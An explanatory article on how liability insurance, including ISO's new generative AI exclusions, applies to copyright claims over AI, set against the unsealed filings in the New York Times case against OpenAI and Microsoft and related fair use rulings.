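# Insurers, AI exclusions and copyright claims after the unsealed New York Times filings

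## What was reported in September 2026, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Liability insurance pays for claims that other people bring against a business. As American companies adopted AI, most of their liability policies did not mention it, but in 2026 some insurers began adding clauses that exclude AI losses. The New York Times and other news publishers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over AI training, and that same year both sides asked the judge to rule in their favor. In September, a trade magazine put both developments in one headline.

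The publishers accuse OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest financial backer, of training AI models on millions of articles without permission. On 17 September 2026, previously redacted parts of a filing in the case became public, as Brittain (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Execs' Quotes Threaten AI Copyright Defense, News Outlets Argue*. The filing quotes Brent Hecht, Microsoft's Director of Applied Science, who had called AI training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history".

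The next day the magazine Insurance Business published an article by Matthew Sellers (2026), *It's the "largest theft of labor in human history"*. The headline continues "Insurers are backing away", and the subheading is "NY Times lawsuit documents raise important risk issue". The magazine ran the article again in its technology section on 21 September, with the same headline and subheading.

The headline makes two claims, that AI training is a theft of historic size and that insurers are withdrawing. It does not state that the first caused the second, though most readers will infer it. It also states the first claim more firmly than its source, Hecht, who wrote "perhaps". The legal news service Law360 kept the hedge as "potentially" in its report *'Astonishing Theft'*. Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, pointed out that Hecht is a research scientist, not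 a board member or the chief executive. Sellers had already described the insurance market as "already nervous" about AI in the subheading of an earlier article, *AI could make humans extinct say researchers* (2026), on 11 September, six days before the passages became public.

The publishers wrote the filing, although one headline could suggest that Microsoft did. The Freelance, a magazine for the London freelance branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, headed its item *The 'largest theft of labor in human history'* (2026) with the further words "AI confession", but the text under the heading correctly attributes the filing to the publishers. Microsoft has not confessed to anything in court. The filing is a 92-page brief that asks Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial on the ground that no fact that matters is in real dispute. The publishers'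 lawyers chose its quotations from internal Microsoft documents obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant records. In its own filing, of 4 September, Microsoft argued that training on books and news articles is lawful and asked the court to rule for it, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

Whether insurers are "backing away", and from what, depends on how a liability policy works.

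### How a liability policy works

Suppose a small advertising agency uses an AI image generator in March 2026 to make three posters for a client. The agency is a deployer, a company that uses someone else's AI model in its own work or products. The company that trained the model is the developer. In June 2027 a photographer sues the agency, alleging that the posters copy three of her photographs. The agency's liability insurance has a limit of $1 million, and the policy runs from January to December.

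In the policy, the insurer promises to pay what the agency becomes legally liable to pay for certain kinds of wrong, including copyright infringement in advertising. Exclusions are clauses that each remove a kind of loss from that cover. An insurer can add one to a standard policy with an endorsement, a page that changes the policy's terms. If a dispute over cover reaches court, the agency generally has to show that the photographer's claim falls within the insurer's promise, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies.

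If the agency's policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer handles the suit like any other copyright claim, whether a designer drew the posters or a model generated them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary policies absorbed AI losses because nothing in them provided otherwise. An endorsement that excludes losses arising from generative AI would probably leave the agency uninsured for the same claim if a model generated the posters.

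The limit is the most that the insurer will pay in damages, so a judgment of $1.2 million would leave the agency to pay $200,000 itself. For a claim of this size, the legal bill is likely to matter more than the limit. Many liability policies include a duty to defend, which means the insurer must pay for the agency's lawyers from the start if the photographer's allegations could fall within the cover, even if they later prove groundless. If the defense costs $250,000 and the photographer settles for $40,000, the insurer pays $290,000, mostly for the defense. If the agency had won outright, the insurer would still have paid the $250,000, so an exclusion that takes away the defense can hurt a company that did nothing wrong.

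A standard general liability policy usually pays defense costs in addition to its limit. Much professional and media insurance deducts them from the limit, which would leave the agency in the example $750,000 for damages.

The effect of the 2026 exclusions also depends on whether a policy is claims-made or occurrence. A claims-made policy covers claims first made during its term, whenever the conduct took place (often with a cut-off date for old conduct). An occurrence policy, the usual form of general liability insurance, covers what happened during its term, even if the lawsuit comes years later. Suppose the agency's insurer adds an AI exclusion when the policy renews on 1 January 2027. Under a claims-made policy, the agency has no cover for the photographer's suit of June 2027, because the suit falls under the new terms. Under an occurrence policy, the agency is still covered, because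 the posters date from March 2026 and fall under the old terms.

The same reasoning applies to the lawsuit in the news. The publishers first sued in 2023, so under a claims-made policy their claim ordinarily falls under the insurance the defendants held then. An exclusion that an insurer first wrote in 2026 would not remove that coverage, but it could apply to later suits by other copyright owners.

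Most business policies last a year, and an insurer cannot normally reduce the cover during that time without the customer's agreement. At renewal, the insurer can raise the price, lower the limit, add an exclusion or decline to continue. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* predicted that many insurers would add the new AI endorsements at renewal. Such a withdrawal spreads through the market over about a year, as policies expire, so hardly any company's insurance can have changed between the unsealing on 17 September and the headline on the 18th.

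### The policies involved

A business of any size buys several liability policies, and one lawsuit can fall inside one of them and outside the rest.

Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance is the basic American business policy. In Lyons's outline, Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", a short list of other wrongs. Coverage B is the only part of the policy that names copyright. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers financial losses that faulty technology products or services cause to customers and others; the law firm Fenwick gives software errors and failures as the typical case. Media liability insurance covers claims over published content, including copyright infringement and defamation. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems, and Fenwick notes that it could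 cover a breach involving an AI system. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, and some against the company, over how they run it. The insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse gives an AI example, the securities class action in which investors allege that a company misled them about what its AI could do.

The photographer's suit fits best under media liability, though it might also fall under Coverage B, since posters are advertising. If every D&O insurer excluded AI, the agency's position against the photographer would be the same. A company therefore learns little from hearing that insurers are backing away from AI until it knows which policy the insurer has changed and whether that policy would have covered a copyright claim.

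### Infringement and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes, even unintentionally, unless a defense applies. An agency could therefore be liable even if it had never seen the photographs and did not know that the image generator had reproduced them.

The key defense for AI training is fair use, which permits some copying of protected works without the owner's permission. Judges decide it case by case on four factors in the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI and Microsoft rely mainly on the first and last. According to Brittain, they argue that training turns articles into something new and that the result does not compete with journalism or replace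 it. This is why the publishers looked for internal remarks about replacing journalism.

American courts have not settled whether training is fair use, and a developer that wins on that question can still owe a very large sum for how it got the books. The first ruling on fair use in generative AI training came in June 2025, in a lawsuit by authors against the developer Anthropic. Judge William Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative" and fair, as Claims Journal reported in *Anthropic Wins Key US Ruling on AI Training in Authors' Copyright Lawsuit*. But he also held that Anthropic had infringed by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library, and ordered a trial on what it owed. The parties later settled.

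Courts reached different results in two other cases. In a July 2026 summary of the case law, Contreras (2026), of the University of Utah, listed a Delaware ruling against the legal research company Ross, which had trained on Thomson Reuters material. An appeals court heard argument in that case in June 2026. Meta won a fair-use ruling in California, but Contreras attributed that to poor lawyering on the other side and read the decision as meaning that training language models is usually not fair use. Insurers pricing this risk have very little settled law to work from.

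### Statutory damages

If a fair use defense fails, the copyright owner can claim its actual losses together with the infringer's profits from the infringement. Both are hard to prove when one article is among millions in a training set. At any time before final judgment, the owner may instead choose statutory damages, which are awarded per infringed work and require no proof of loss. Section 504(c) of title 17 of the U.S. Code (2025) sets the amounts, which Congress last raised in 1999. The totals in the last two columns are simple multiplication.

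| What the court finds | Who must prove it | Per work | Three photographs | One million works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infringement | Owner | $750 to $30,000 | $2,250 to $90,000 | $750 million to $30 billion |
| Willful infringement | Owner | Up to $150,000 | Up to $450,000 | Up to $150 billion |
| Innocent infringement | Infringer | As little as $200 | As little as $600 | As little as $200 million |

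Even the worst result for the agency fits within its $1 million limit. A developer could owe far more because of the number of works involved, since the legal minimum in damages for a million works is $750 million.

The last column is not a forecast. A court multiplies the award by the number of works, not the number of copies. According to the House report printed with the U.S. Code, one infringer owes one award for one work, however many separate acts of infringement there were. A developer that ran the same article through training a hundred times would owe one award for it. All the parts of a compilation also count as a single work. If a court treated a newspaper issue of a hundred articles as a compilation, the total for that issue would be a hundredth of what it would be if each article counted separately. An owner who registered the copyright too late cannot claim statutory damages.

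Willful infringement raises the maximum statutory award fivefold. Section 504 does not define the term, but courts generally take it to mean that the infringer knew the copying was unlawful or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. The copyright owner must prove willfulness, and even then the higher award is at the judge's discretion. A mistaken but reasonable belief in fair use eliminates statutory damages only for certain infringers, such as nonprofit libraries, schools and public broadcasters. A commercial developer with the same belief still owes at least the ordinary minimum, though the belief is good evidence against willfulness.

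A developer's internal messages about the copying can therefore change the size of an award. They can also affect who pays, because liability policies commonly exclude wrongs the policyholder committed knowingly.

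## What did the unsealed documents say, and where does the lawsuit stand?

Five news groups filed the brief together: the New York Times Company, eight newspapers in the Daily News group (among them the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post), the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. They first filed it on 4 September 2026, with the traffic figures and much else blacked out. The 17 September version restored most of those passages, according to *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026).

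Much of the press coverage comes from writers and publications with a stake in the dispute. The New York Times reported on the brief and is also a plaintiff, and Constantin called the plaintiffs direct peers of her publication. Moren (2026), in *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*, called the passages "truly damning" and disclosed that he is one of the authors in the settlement with Anthropic.

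### Brent Hecht's remarks

The brief opens with two quotations from Hecht, taken from different documents. In the first, Hecht predicted that the public would regard the use of its work in large models as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft* (2026) presented this as a prediction, but Katz's *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (2026) has Hecht himself describing the copying as theft. In the second document, the source of the "largest theft" headlines, Hecht gave his own view, qualified with "perhaps".

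The meaning of a third remark depends on its context, and two accounts read it differently. Hecht wrote of "a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'". In Rijo's account, he meant that a fair use victory for the AI companies would make a mockery of the doctrine. Ars Technica, which Moren quotes, took him to be describing the plan to scrape news on a large scale, which would make the remark closer to an accusation against his employer than a worry about what a court might decide.

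An employee's belief that the copying was wrong is not one of the four fair use factors. In a 2021 case between Google and Oracle, the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use. Copyright also does not protect labor as such. In a 1991 case that OpenAI cites, the Supreme Court held that copyright's primary objective "is not to reward the labor of authors". So even if Hecht is right that AI companies took an enormous amount of labor without paying for it, a court could still find no infringement.

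Hecht's remarks matter more to willfulness. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News papers, told Brittain that the evidence shows both companies "knew that what they were doing was wrong". Hecht's remarks alone are weak support for that, because a research scientist's opinion does not establish what the executives who approved the training believed. Because Hecht works for Microsoft, the publishers can generally use his statements about his work as evidence against Microsoft, but that rule does not let them use his words against OpenAI.

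### The evidence that chatbots replace news sites

The documents could do the defendants more harm on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original works. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were "largely substitutive" and would become more so as they improved. Turley knows how people use ChatGPT, and his remark bears directly on whether it competes with journalism. Alan Chapell, a privacy specialist whom Rijo quotes, thought such an admission "likely eviscerates" the fair use defense.

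Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots had, to some extent, replaced visits to the underlying source, and that anyone who wants to use paywalled material should license it. The second statement supports a different kind of market harm, the loss of license fees. OpenAI and Microsoft have both signed licensing deals with publishers, which is evidence that a licensing market exists. But both California judges who ruled on AI training in 2025 refused to count lost fees for training licenses as market harm. They considered the argument circular, because a copyright owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair.

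In another Microsoft document, an employee warned that the company's AI content strategy "has started a 'doom loop'" that would hurt both its models and the web. Chatbots keep readers away from websites, the websites earn less and publish less, and the models then have less good material to draw on. The warning also bears on the fourth factor, since courts ask what would happen to the market if everyone did what the defendant did. But it is a forecast about the web as a whole, and the publishers still have to show harm to the market for the articles they are suing over.

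The 94 percent figure comes from Microsoft's own data. The company compared how often people clicked on links to a site in ordinary Bing search results with how often they clicked in Bing Chat, the chatbot it later renamed Copilot. Clicks were 87 to 93 percent lower in the chatbot for New York Times sites, 83 to 91 percent lower for Daily News sites and 51 to 94 percent lower for Ziff Davis sites. The 94 percent is the largest drop for any site in the comparison. If 100 of every 1,000 people who see a link in Bing's search results click on it, a 94 percent drop means that only 6 of every 1,000 would click on it in the chatbot.

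A publisher's loss of readers depends on how many people used the chatbot in place of a search engine, so this large difference does not mean that a publisher lost 94 percent of its readers. In a Microsoft survey that the publishers also cite, 37.2 percent of Copilot users said they would otherwise have used conventional web search. Other figures in the brief are consistent with the click data. The publishers state that 87.78 percent of ChatGPT users visit no outside website during a search, against 26.91 percent for Google. Among Times subscribers who use ChatGPT for news, 36 percent said they no longer needed news from the Times at all. An OpenAI engineer wrote that users "won't click" links, as Southern (2026) reported in *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer*.

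The click data also have little to do with training. A model's training data stop at a cutoff date, so a chatbot usually answers a question about this morning's news by fetching web pages and summarizing them. Those summaries would draw readers away from the pages even if the developer had never trained the model on a news article. The publishers are suing over both fetching and training, and a judge could find that fetching is infringement but training is fair use.

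### The defendants' arguments

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats training and fetching separately. On training, the company argues that all four factors favor it:

| Factor | OpenAI's argument about training |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose of the use | Journalists wrote the articles for human readers. OpenAI used them to extract patterns of language and facts, so that a model could write new text. |
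| Nature of the work | The articles are published and mostly factual. They include sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. |
| Amount taken | Training requires whole articles, and OpenAI designed its models not to display them. |
| Effect on the market | ChatGPT does not replace the articles' wording, and the publishers have lost neither traffic nor revenue because of it. |

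OpenAI's best-known figure comes from its expert, who searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim matches with the publishers' works. The publishers' experts found even lower rates in their own analyses, and the longest passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words. When the publishers' experts tried to extract text, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that are not public, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works they tested. From those works they obtained less than 4.4 percent of the text on average.

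These numbers are good evidence that ChatGPT is not a way to read the Times for free. The rate looks especially small because most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with news. At the same rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim matches. But Turley was not writing about verbatim copying. A reader who gets the substance of an article from ChatGPT in different words may have no reason to open the article.

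OpenAI argues that copyright does not protect publishers against that kind of loss. It relies on the Google Books case, a 2015 decision by the federal appeals court for New York that Judge Stein must follow. Google had scanned millions of whole books and showed short snippets of them in search results. The court accepted that an author could lose a sale because of a snippet, for instance if the reader only wanted to check a date. But it held that such losses generally fall outside copyright, because copyright does not protect historical facts. If that reasoning covers chatbots, the publishers could lose even if Turley is right that ChatGPT replaces news sites.

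The publishers can reply that Google's snippets helped people find books, while a chatbot's answer often leaves readers with no need to open the article. Microsoft's click data help the publishers most on this point. This part of the case may well depend on whether Stein sees the loss of those clicks as competition with the articles themselves or only with the facts in them.

OpenAI also denies that the harm has happened. Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired, examined data on individual users and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts criticized this study but produced none showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. The Times has more subscribers and revenue than ever. Goldfarb's result and Microsoft's data can both be correct, since people may click less in a chatbot than in a search engine but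 still visit news sites as often as before by other routes. Growing revenue is weaker evidence, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT.

The age of the articles may be a stronger point for OpenAI. Over 95 percent of the works the Times is suing over date from before November 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. Training a model on an article from 1975 seems unlikely to lose the Times a reader today. The publishers' best evidence of substitution concerns current news, which ChatGPT mostly fetches from the web rather than learns in training.

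OpenAI argues that when ChatGPT fetches pages, it extracts facts from them and writes an original answer with links to the sources. It says that over 96 percent of the copies the publishers complain of were only short snippets in Bing search results. It also argues that the publishers implicitly gave permission. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors to stay away, and OpenAI had published instructions for blocking its software. The Times waited nearly a year before blocking it.

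Microsoft makes a similar case for Copilot. According to AInauten's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*, the company gave 8.2 million Copilot conversations to an expert the publishers had hired, and argues that the chatbot rarely reproduced even a full sentence of an article or book. Like OpenAI's figures, this is one party's account of evidence that the other side disputes.

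### Why the quotations are not findings

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) observed that the records the two sides describe "barely overlap". That is normal at this stage, because each side's lawyers pick the most helpful items from a very large body of documents and testimony. No judge or jury has yet decided what any of those items prove. The publishers had no reason to quote any messages in which Microsoft employees disagreed with Hecht, and OpenAI had no reason to dwell on Turley's messages.

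The quotations can still affect the outcome. A judge deciding a motion for summary judgment must read the evidence most favorably to the side opposing it. Turley's remark may not be enough for the publishers to win without a trial, but it could help stop OpenAI from doing so by showing a real dispute over market harm. Goldfarb's study could likewise help OpenAI defeat the publishers' motion. Hecht's remarks are less useful here because they are mostly a research scientist's opinions about fairness and law, which the judge can settle without them.

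### The Justice Department and other outsiders

The US Justice Department sided with the defendants on 1 September 2026, three days before the motions. It told Stein that training on copyrighted texts is fair use and should not expose developers to broad liability, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported. The statement gives the government's view of the law but does not bind the judge, and the government has no inside knowledge of what ChatGPT did to the publishers' business.

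On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings in support of fair use. The filers include the US government, library associations, law professors and the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI did not mention any filings in support of the publishers.

OpenAI also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had asked the day before to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia considers it probably fair to train the models behind ChatGPT, but not to fetch web pages and reproduce them in answers. This position fits the evidence fairly well, because the click data concern fetching and OpenAI's arguments about old articles concern training.

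### Other American rulings on training

Of the three other cases with rulings on training, only the one against Ross has reached a decision on appeal.

| Case | What the developer trained | Court and date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | A legal search tool, on summaries from the Westlaw database | Delaware, February 2025; appeals court, September 2026 | Not fair use |
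| Bartz v. Anthropic | The Claude models, on books | California, June 2025 | Training fair, but keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta | The Llama models, on books | California, June 2025 | Fair, on the evidence these authors offered |

The appeals court decided the Ross case on 29 September, twelve days after the unsealing. Ross had used summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors wrote for Westlaw. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them, according to the ABA Journal, and the appeals court agreed. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

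Madigan, of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the ruling's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). The Authors Alliance, which favors broad fair use, thought the court was wrong even to let Thomson Reuters claim copyright in the summaries, and complained of "a disservice to fair use" (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

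However, Ross is a weak guide to the OpenAI case. Ross's tool did not generate text, and it competed directly with Westlaw, whose summaries Ross had copied. Jahner (2026) noted both differences before the ruling, in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. The appeals court called the matter an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The court sits in Philadelphia, so its decisions do not bind a judge in New York. The publishers can still use the ruling. If Turley's "largely substitutive" means that ChatGPT competes with news sites as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw, the two cases look more alike.

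The two California judges disagreed about market harm. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup saw no harm that copyright recognizes in a model that helps people write competing books. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that a flood of competing works could be the kind of harm that defeats fair use, even if none of them copied the originals. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. Meta won because the authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of it. The news publishers have offered much more evidence of market harm, and several of the filings supporting OpenAI attack the dilution theory, which suggests that OpenAI's supporters see a risk that Stein will accept it.

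### The state of the case

The publishers filed their opposition to the defendants' motions in October, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Stein had not ruled on any of the motions by 2 November 2026, when Rijo reported that the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works. Williams (2026) still described the law as unsettled three days later in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

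A group of authors has a parallel motion before the same judge. They accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of pirating their books as well as training on them, according to the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs. Given the Anthropic ruling, the piracy claim could succeed even if Stein rules that training is fair use.

Stein could rule for either side, or split the case between training and fetching. He could also decide that the evidence on market harm conflicts too much for summary judgment and send that question to trial. The losing side can eventually appeal to the court that decided Google Books. That court's ruling would bind federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

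## Which policies paid for copyright claims, and what do the new AI exclusions remove?

Before 2026, a business whose advertisement copied a photograph was usually insured for the claim, but a developer that copied millions of articles to train a model had, at best, an arguable case for cover. The new AI exclusions therefore remove more copyright cover from ordinary businesses that use AI than from developers.

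### General liability

Most American insurers base their commercial general liability (CGL) policies on a standard form from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Coverage B of that form covers infringing another's "copyright, trade dress or slogan in your 'advertisement'", as quoted in Skidmore's *What Every Lawyer Should Know About Insurance Coverage for Intellectual Property Risk* (2026). (Trade dress is the distinctive look of a product or its packaging.) An advertisement here means a notice to the public, or to part of the market, that promotes the policyholder's own goods or services. According to Thompson Coe's *Coverage for Copyright Infringement in the Marketing of Computer Software*, which gives the insurers' view of the form, online material counts, but only the parts of a website that promote those goods or services.

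Coverage B also has an intellectual property exclusion, which dates from the 2001 edition of the form. It removes coverage for injury arising out of the infringement of a copyright, patent, trademark or trade secret, except for infringement of copyright, trade dress or slogan in the policyholder's own advertisement. Without that exception, the exclusion would cancel coverage that Coverage B grants.

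Together, these clauses leave a copyright claim covered only if the infringing copy appeared in the policyholder's own advertisement. A developer that copies articles onto its servers to train a model has not put them in an advertisement. Coverage A doesn't apply either, because copying an article causes no bodily injury or damage to tangible property. Claims over training data were therefore largely outside CGL insurance more than twenty years before insurers began writing AI exclusions.

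Another exclusion in the standard form removes most of Coverage B, including copyright, from businesses such as advertisers, broadcasters, publishers, companies that design websites for others, and providers of internet search, access, content or services. A developer that runs an online chatbot could well be one of these, and the advertising agency whose posters copied three photographs certainly is. The agency was also promoting a client's goods rather than its own, so it would probably get nothing from Coverage B and would have to rely on media liability insurance.

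The advertising cover is valuable to other businesses mainly because it includes a duty to defend, which courts apply generously. Skidmore lists a May 2025 ruling by a federal court in California on whether Liberty Mutual had to defend a company that Vans accused of copying its trade dress. The court found it enough that Vans had alleged infringement in connection with advertising. In January 2026 a court in Tennessee required Cincinnati Insurance to defend a company because the policy's exclusions might not apply to one of the claims against it. Neither suit was decided on copyright, but courts determine whether an insurer must defend a copyright claim in the same way, by comparing the allegations with the policy wording.

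### Tech E&O

There is no standard tech E&O form, and terms vary a good deal between insurers. A 2014 form from the London insurer Beazley, available from ePerils (2016), covers claims over an error that "results in the failure of Technology Products" to perform their function, and claims for copyright infringement "with respect to software Technology Products".

A complaint that a developer copied articles to build a model does not fit the clause about failure, since the model may work well. The developer has a better argument under the copyright clause. Beazley probably wrote that clause for disputes in which one software company accuses another of copying its code. But a model is software too, and the developer could argue that copying articles to make one is infringement "with respect to" a software product. The insurer would answer that the clause concerns software that infringes, and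 that the copying took place before the software existed. Both readings are plausible, and that uncertainty would help the developer get its defense costs paid.

Some professional liability policies cover copyright claims without mentioning copyright, because they cover negligent errors in general and do not exclude intellectual property. Skidmore gives two examples from 2026. In February, a federal court in Massachusetts held that an insurer had to defend a real estate business against copyright claims, although the policy excluded "conversion, misappropriation" and theft of funds or "other property". In May, a bankruptcy court in Wisconsin held that Hiscox had to defend CivilGEO, which makes engineering software, against copyright claims under a professional policy with a technology endorsement. Both rulings concern the duty to defend, which is easier to establish than the duty to pay damages.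 In September 2025, a New York court ordered Travelers to pay for both the defense and settlement of a trademark suit against the publisher Scholastic.

### Media liability

Media insurers write their policies to cover copyright claims. Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Media Liability Coverage* (2014) is an endorsement that adds media cover to a tech E&O policy. It covers claims that include "Copyright infringement, plagiarism, piracy", and defines piracy as the unauthorized use or reproduction of copyrighted material. Beazley's insurance for technology companies also lists copyright infringement under its media cover, which applies to the companies' own advertising and to services they perform for others.

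The Philadelphia form suits a publisher or an advertiser much better than a developer. It covers the "gathering" and "compilation" of media content, which means the policyholder's own material, published or to be published through the outlets listed in the policy. "Gathering" and "compilation" could also describe how developers collect training data, but the articles in a training set belong to other people, and the developer has no plan to publish them.

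Two exclusions in the same form make the developer's position worse. They remove coverage for claims over "copyright infringement arising from software or computer hardware" and over "unauthorized access or any other wrongful access" to any website. Philadelphia wrote the website-access exclusion years before ChatGPT, and it does not mention AI, but an insurer could use it if publishers accused a developer of getting around a paywall or ignoring a site's instructions to automated visitors.

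Even if a policy covers a claim, other terms limit what the insurer pays. The form's definition of damages excludes "statutory penalties" and the multiplied part of any multiplied damages. An insurer might argue that this excludes some of a statutory damages award, particularly the extra amount for willful infringement. All claims from connected acts also count as one claim with one limit, so a hundred publishers suing over the same training run would probably share that limit. Defense costs reduce it further.

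### Cyber and D&O

Most cyber policies exclude intellectual property claims in some form, according to Skidmore. Some have no such exclusion, and others exclude only certain kinds, such as patents, trade secrets and copyright in software. An exclusion for software copyright might not apply to a claim over a photograph, but the policyholder would still need to show that the policy covers the claim, and most cyber coverage is for data breaches and attacks.

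Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* describes a cyber endorsement that the insurer Axa XL has added for companies that build their own generative models. It covers "usage rights infringement", meaning a negligent failure to get permission to use material such as copyrighted works. The negligence requirement could make this cover narrow, because developers usually copy articles on purpose and argue that they need no permission under fair use.

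D&O insurance seldom pays for a copyright claim directly. According to the insurance broker Conner Strong's *D&O Insurance Policy Exclusions* (2018), a publicly traded company's policy covers the company itself only for securities claims, which are suits over its shares. A private company has much broader cover for claims against itself, so many insurers add an intellectual property exclusion. A private-company form from Beazley (2016) excludes claims "in any way involving" advertising liability, which includes copyright infringement in advertising.

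A copyright loss could still lead to a D&O claim. If a judgment over training data caused a developer's share price to collapse, investors might sue its leaders for hiding the risk. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), in *AI Risk*, describe a similar suit unrelated to copyright. Investors sued Telus International after its shares fell, alleging that the company had failed to disclose that its AI services would displace more profitable ones. The three lawyers, who represent policyholders, think traditional D&O insurance is well suited to such claims.

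### ISO's three endorsements

In January 2026 ISO introduced three endorsements that exclude generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to use them.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if the injury arises out of generative AI | Effect on copyright cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Removes it |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Personal and advertising injury only | Removes it |
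| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage | None |

CG 35 08 changes a separate policy, which covers harm caused by goods a business has sold or work it has finished. That policy never covered copyright claims. CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 have the same effect on a copyright claim under a CGL policy. An insurer worried only about copied pictures and defamatory text can use CG 40 48 and still cover claims from customers physically injured because of an AI tool's advice.

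Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover for any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", including but not limited to text, images, audio, video and code.

Verisk told the insurance agents' association Big "I" that it had based the definition on sources from the government and the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The definition clearly includes chatbots and image generators, and probably also email features that suggest replies and photo-editing tools that fill in missing backgrounds. A spam filter is a harder case because it learns from data and gives a verdict on each message, but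 few people would call that verdict a response.

The exclusion also doesn't specify whose use of AI counts. ISO issued an assault exclusion in the same batch of forms, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the wording of both. The assault exclusion applies to assaults "committed by anyone", but the AI exclusion has no such words. An insurer can argue that the AI exclusion therefore applies no matter who used the AI, even a supplier who didn't tell the policyholder. The policyholder can reply that ISO would have included "anyone" if it had meant that. On the text alone, the insurer has the better argument, because the exclusion depends on what the injury arose out of, not on who used the system.

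### The reach of "arising out of"

Courts usually read "arising out of" to require only a causal connection (Crawford 2026, *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*). Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* adds that the insurer may not need to show that AI was the only cause of the loss.

Suppose a company's advertisement contains a photograph that the company had no right to use. If a designer copied the photograph from a website and used a chatbot only to check the caption's spelling, AI played no part in the infringement, and the exclusion should not apply. If an image generator produced the copy, the exclusion does apply. Cases in between are more difficult, such as when the designer asked a chatbot to recommend a photograph and then copied it themselves. The designer would have used a different picture without the chatbot, so AI is causally connected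 to the infringement, but a person did the copying.

Small changes in wording change which claims an exclusion removes. Conner Strong contrasts D&O exclusions that begin with a phrase like "arising out of" with much narrower ones that remove only claims "for" a particular wrong. Some AI exclusions are wider than ISO's. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that removes any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the insured. An insurer might try to use that wording to refuse even the claim in which the chatbot only checked the spelling. But because the clause refers to use "by the insured", it might not apply where a supplier used the AI, whereas ISO's wording arguably would.

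### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader clause, which it calls absolute and intends for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. (Fiduciary insurance covers claims over how a company runs its employee benefit plans.) The clause removes coverage for claims that arise from, or can be attributed to, the "use, deployment, or development" of AI, even if the AI's role is only alleged.

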